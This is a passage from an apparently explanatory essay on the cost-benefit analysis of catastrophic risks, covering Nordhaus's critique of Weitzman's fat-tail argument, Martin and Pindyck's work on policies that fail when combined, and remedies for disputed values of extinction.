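| Largest welfare loss the analyst allows | Expected loss if each further fall is 20 times less likely | Expected loss if each further fall is 5 times less likely |
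|---|---|---|
| 6 (an ordinary death, on Jones's assumption) | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 99 | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| 9,999 | 0.018 | 0.17 |
| No cap | 0.019 | No limit |

The fat tail makes little difference if the cap is the value of an ordinary death, but it makes the expected loss about nine times as large if the cap is 9,999. With the fat tail, raising the cap from 99 to 9,999 lowers the break-even probability by a factor of five.

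### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010) argues in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem requires unrealistic preferences. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function, society should pay even if the probability of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus says that societies actually accept a tiny risk of total ruin when preventing it is extremely expensive. If L is capped at $82 quadrillion, deflection breaks even at a probability of 1 in 8,200. At a probability of 1 in 10 billion, deflection would be worth about $8 million.

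Government spending is weaker evidence for this view. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, a summary of the argument, cites the small US budget for tracking asteroids as a sign that society tolerates such risks, but Posner took the same budget as a sign that the government was neglecting them.

Nordhaus also points out that a fat tail alone does not make Weitzman's measure of expected loss unlimited. In Nordhaus's simplified version, γ must also exceed one plus a number that describes how thin the tail is. He estimated that number from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for falls of at least 15%, so γ would have to exceed 5.2. He considers even a γ of 4 higher than economists normally observe.

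For falls of more than 70%, however, his estimate was only 2.4, which lowers the limit on γ to 3.4. That is within the range of 2 to 5 that Martin and Pindyck report is usually used in finance and macroeconomics. But the estimate is imprecise, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. National collapses may also be a poor guide to global ones, since a ruined country can still get help from abroad.

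He also objects that the theorem describes a danger but does not include a policy. If no available policy could stop the very worst asteroids, then r is zero for them, and they should not affect the decision, however large the loss.

Nordhaus also uses ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Weitzman had already considered such a limit and argued that the damage from a given temperature could still be practically unlimited.

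Weitzman responded to an earlier version of these objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agrees that nobody would pay an infinite amount and that a cap is easy to add. He wants the cap to reflect the loss of civilisation or the natural world, which he presumes is very large. But he argues that the result then depends on where the analyst sets the cap, and that there is little evidence to guide that choice. Both points seem right. The infinity does not justify unlimited spending on safety, but a break-even probability for a fat-tailed risk means little unless the analyst also states the cap.

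### Policies that pass alone but fail together

Analysts can go wrong by testing policies one at a time, even with an agreed value for each loss. To show how, Martin and Pindyck measure each policy's benefit as the largest share of consumption people would give up forever to avoid the catastrophe it targets, and its cost as the share they would have to give up.

In one example, averting the first catastrophe is worth 60% of consumption and costs 20%, while averting the second is worth 20% and costs 10%. With γ = 3, averting both is worth only 61.7%. Once society has averted the first, averting the second is worth about 4% of what people have left, less than its 10% cost.

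This happens for two reasons. Paying for the first policy makes people poorer, so paying for the second hurts more. Averting the first catastrophe also makes the future richer on average, and richer people suffer less from a given percentage loss. If society ignored the first catastrophe, the second policy would have to remove 42% of the risk it targets to break even. Once society averts the first, r* rises to about 260%, so even complete protection against the second would not be worth 10% of consumption.

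It can even be a mistake to start with the best single policy. In another example from Martin and Pindyck, with γ = 2, averting catastrophe A is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%. Averting B is worth 37.5% and costs 20%, and C is the same as B. The table converts their results into the permanent rise in consumption that would be equally good, after paying for the policies:

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption given up | Equivalent rise in consumption |
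|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 33% |
| B | 20% | 28% |
| A and B | 47% | 39% |
| B and C | 36% | 41% |
| A, B and C | 57% | 37% |

If society can avert only one catastrophe, it does best to avert A, but when it can avert more than one, the best plan is to avert B and C and accept the risk of A.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to seven real dangers, using figures they call speculative. Each policy is worth adopting when considered alone, but when all seven are considered together with γ = 2, society should adopt only five, leaving out those against earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With γ = 4, it should adopt the climate policy but not those against bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

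These effects disappear when γ is 1. They are negligible for a few cheap policies, such as the standard one, but matter when there are many policies. If averting each of a large number of dangers costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, society should avert only 17 of them when γ is 2 and six when γ is 4.

Dangers that society does not avert have the opposite effect, because they make the future poorer, which raises the value of protection against everything else if γ is above 1. Martin and Pindyck estimate that eliminating major pandemics is worth more than 10% of consumption, and that a good part of this value comes from the separate threat of economic disasters. An analyst who studies pandemics alone may therefore set the break-even probability for one policy too high, yet recommend too many policies in total.

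### Remedies for disputed values

One remedy is to publish a break-even curve with the value of the loss (L) on one axis and the reduction in its probability (Δp) on the other. For the standard policy, the curve shows every pair whose product is $2 billion. Readers can apply their own value for L, or start from a probability and solve for L. If the annual risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million and the policy removes a tenth of it, the policy breaks even when L is $2 quintillion, or 24 times the value of everyone alive. Readers then only have to judge whether counting future generations makes the loss that large.

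The curve does not show how the size of a loss is related to its probability. Disasters that kill more people are usually less likely, so a reader who chooses a larger loss should often choose a smaller probability as well. Each point on the curve also represents a single loss, although a fat-tailed risk covers a wide range of losses.

Another remedy is to count only people alive today, which Shulman and Thornley favour for government policy. They expect voters to reject the sacrifices that counting future people could require, such as cuts to pensions and medical care, or permanently isolated colonies. In their calculation, leaving out future Americans reduces the benefit by only about a fifth. They would add far-future projects, such as refuges, only if present people are willing to pay for them.

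This approach ignores the difference between extinction and a catastrophe from which humanity might recover. It treats the death of all 8.2 billion people as only 2.5% worse than the death of 8 billion. It also makes the threshold depend on timing. A disaster 150 years from now would kill almost nobody alive today, so L would be close to zero and almost no probability would be high enough to justify preventing it. "Present people" may mean only a country's own citizens, but Shulman and Thornley see a case for counting foreigners, as the Biden administration did when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions.

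Finally, Congress could fix the value in law. Agencies could no longer choose whatever value suited a rule, and analyses of different catastrophes would be easier to compare. But a number in a statute can make an ethical choice look like a technical one, and legislators would have to choose among standards that already conflict. For example, Shulman and Thornley value their 0.1-point reduction in risk at $646 billion using the transportation department's lowest VSL. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, a figure based on US medical practice, the same reduction is worth $412 billion, just above the package's $400 billion cost. At the older medical standard of $50,000, it is worth $206 billion, well below that cost.

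A law could also fix only the value of a living person and leave future generations out of the official figure. The agency would then report how many times larger than that figure the loss must be for the policy to pass (24 times in the extinction example), and elected officials would have to defend their answer on whether the loss is that large.
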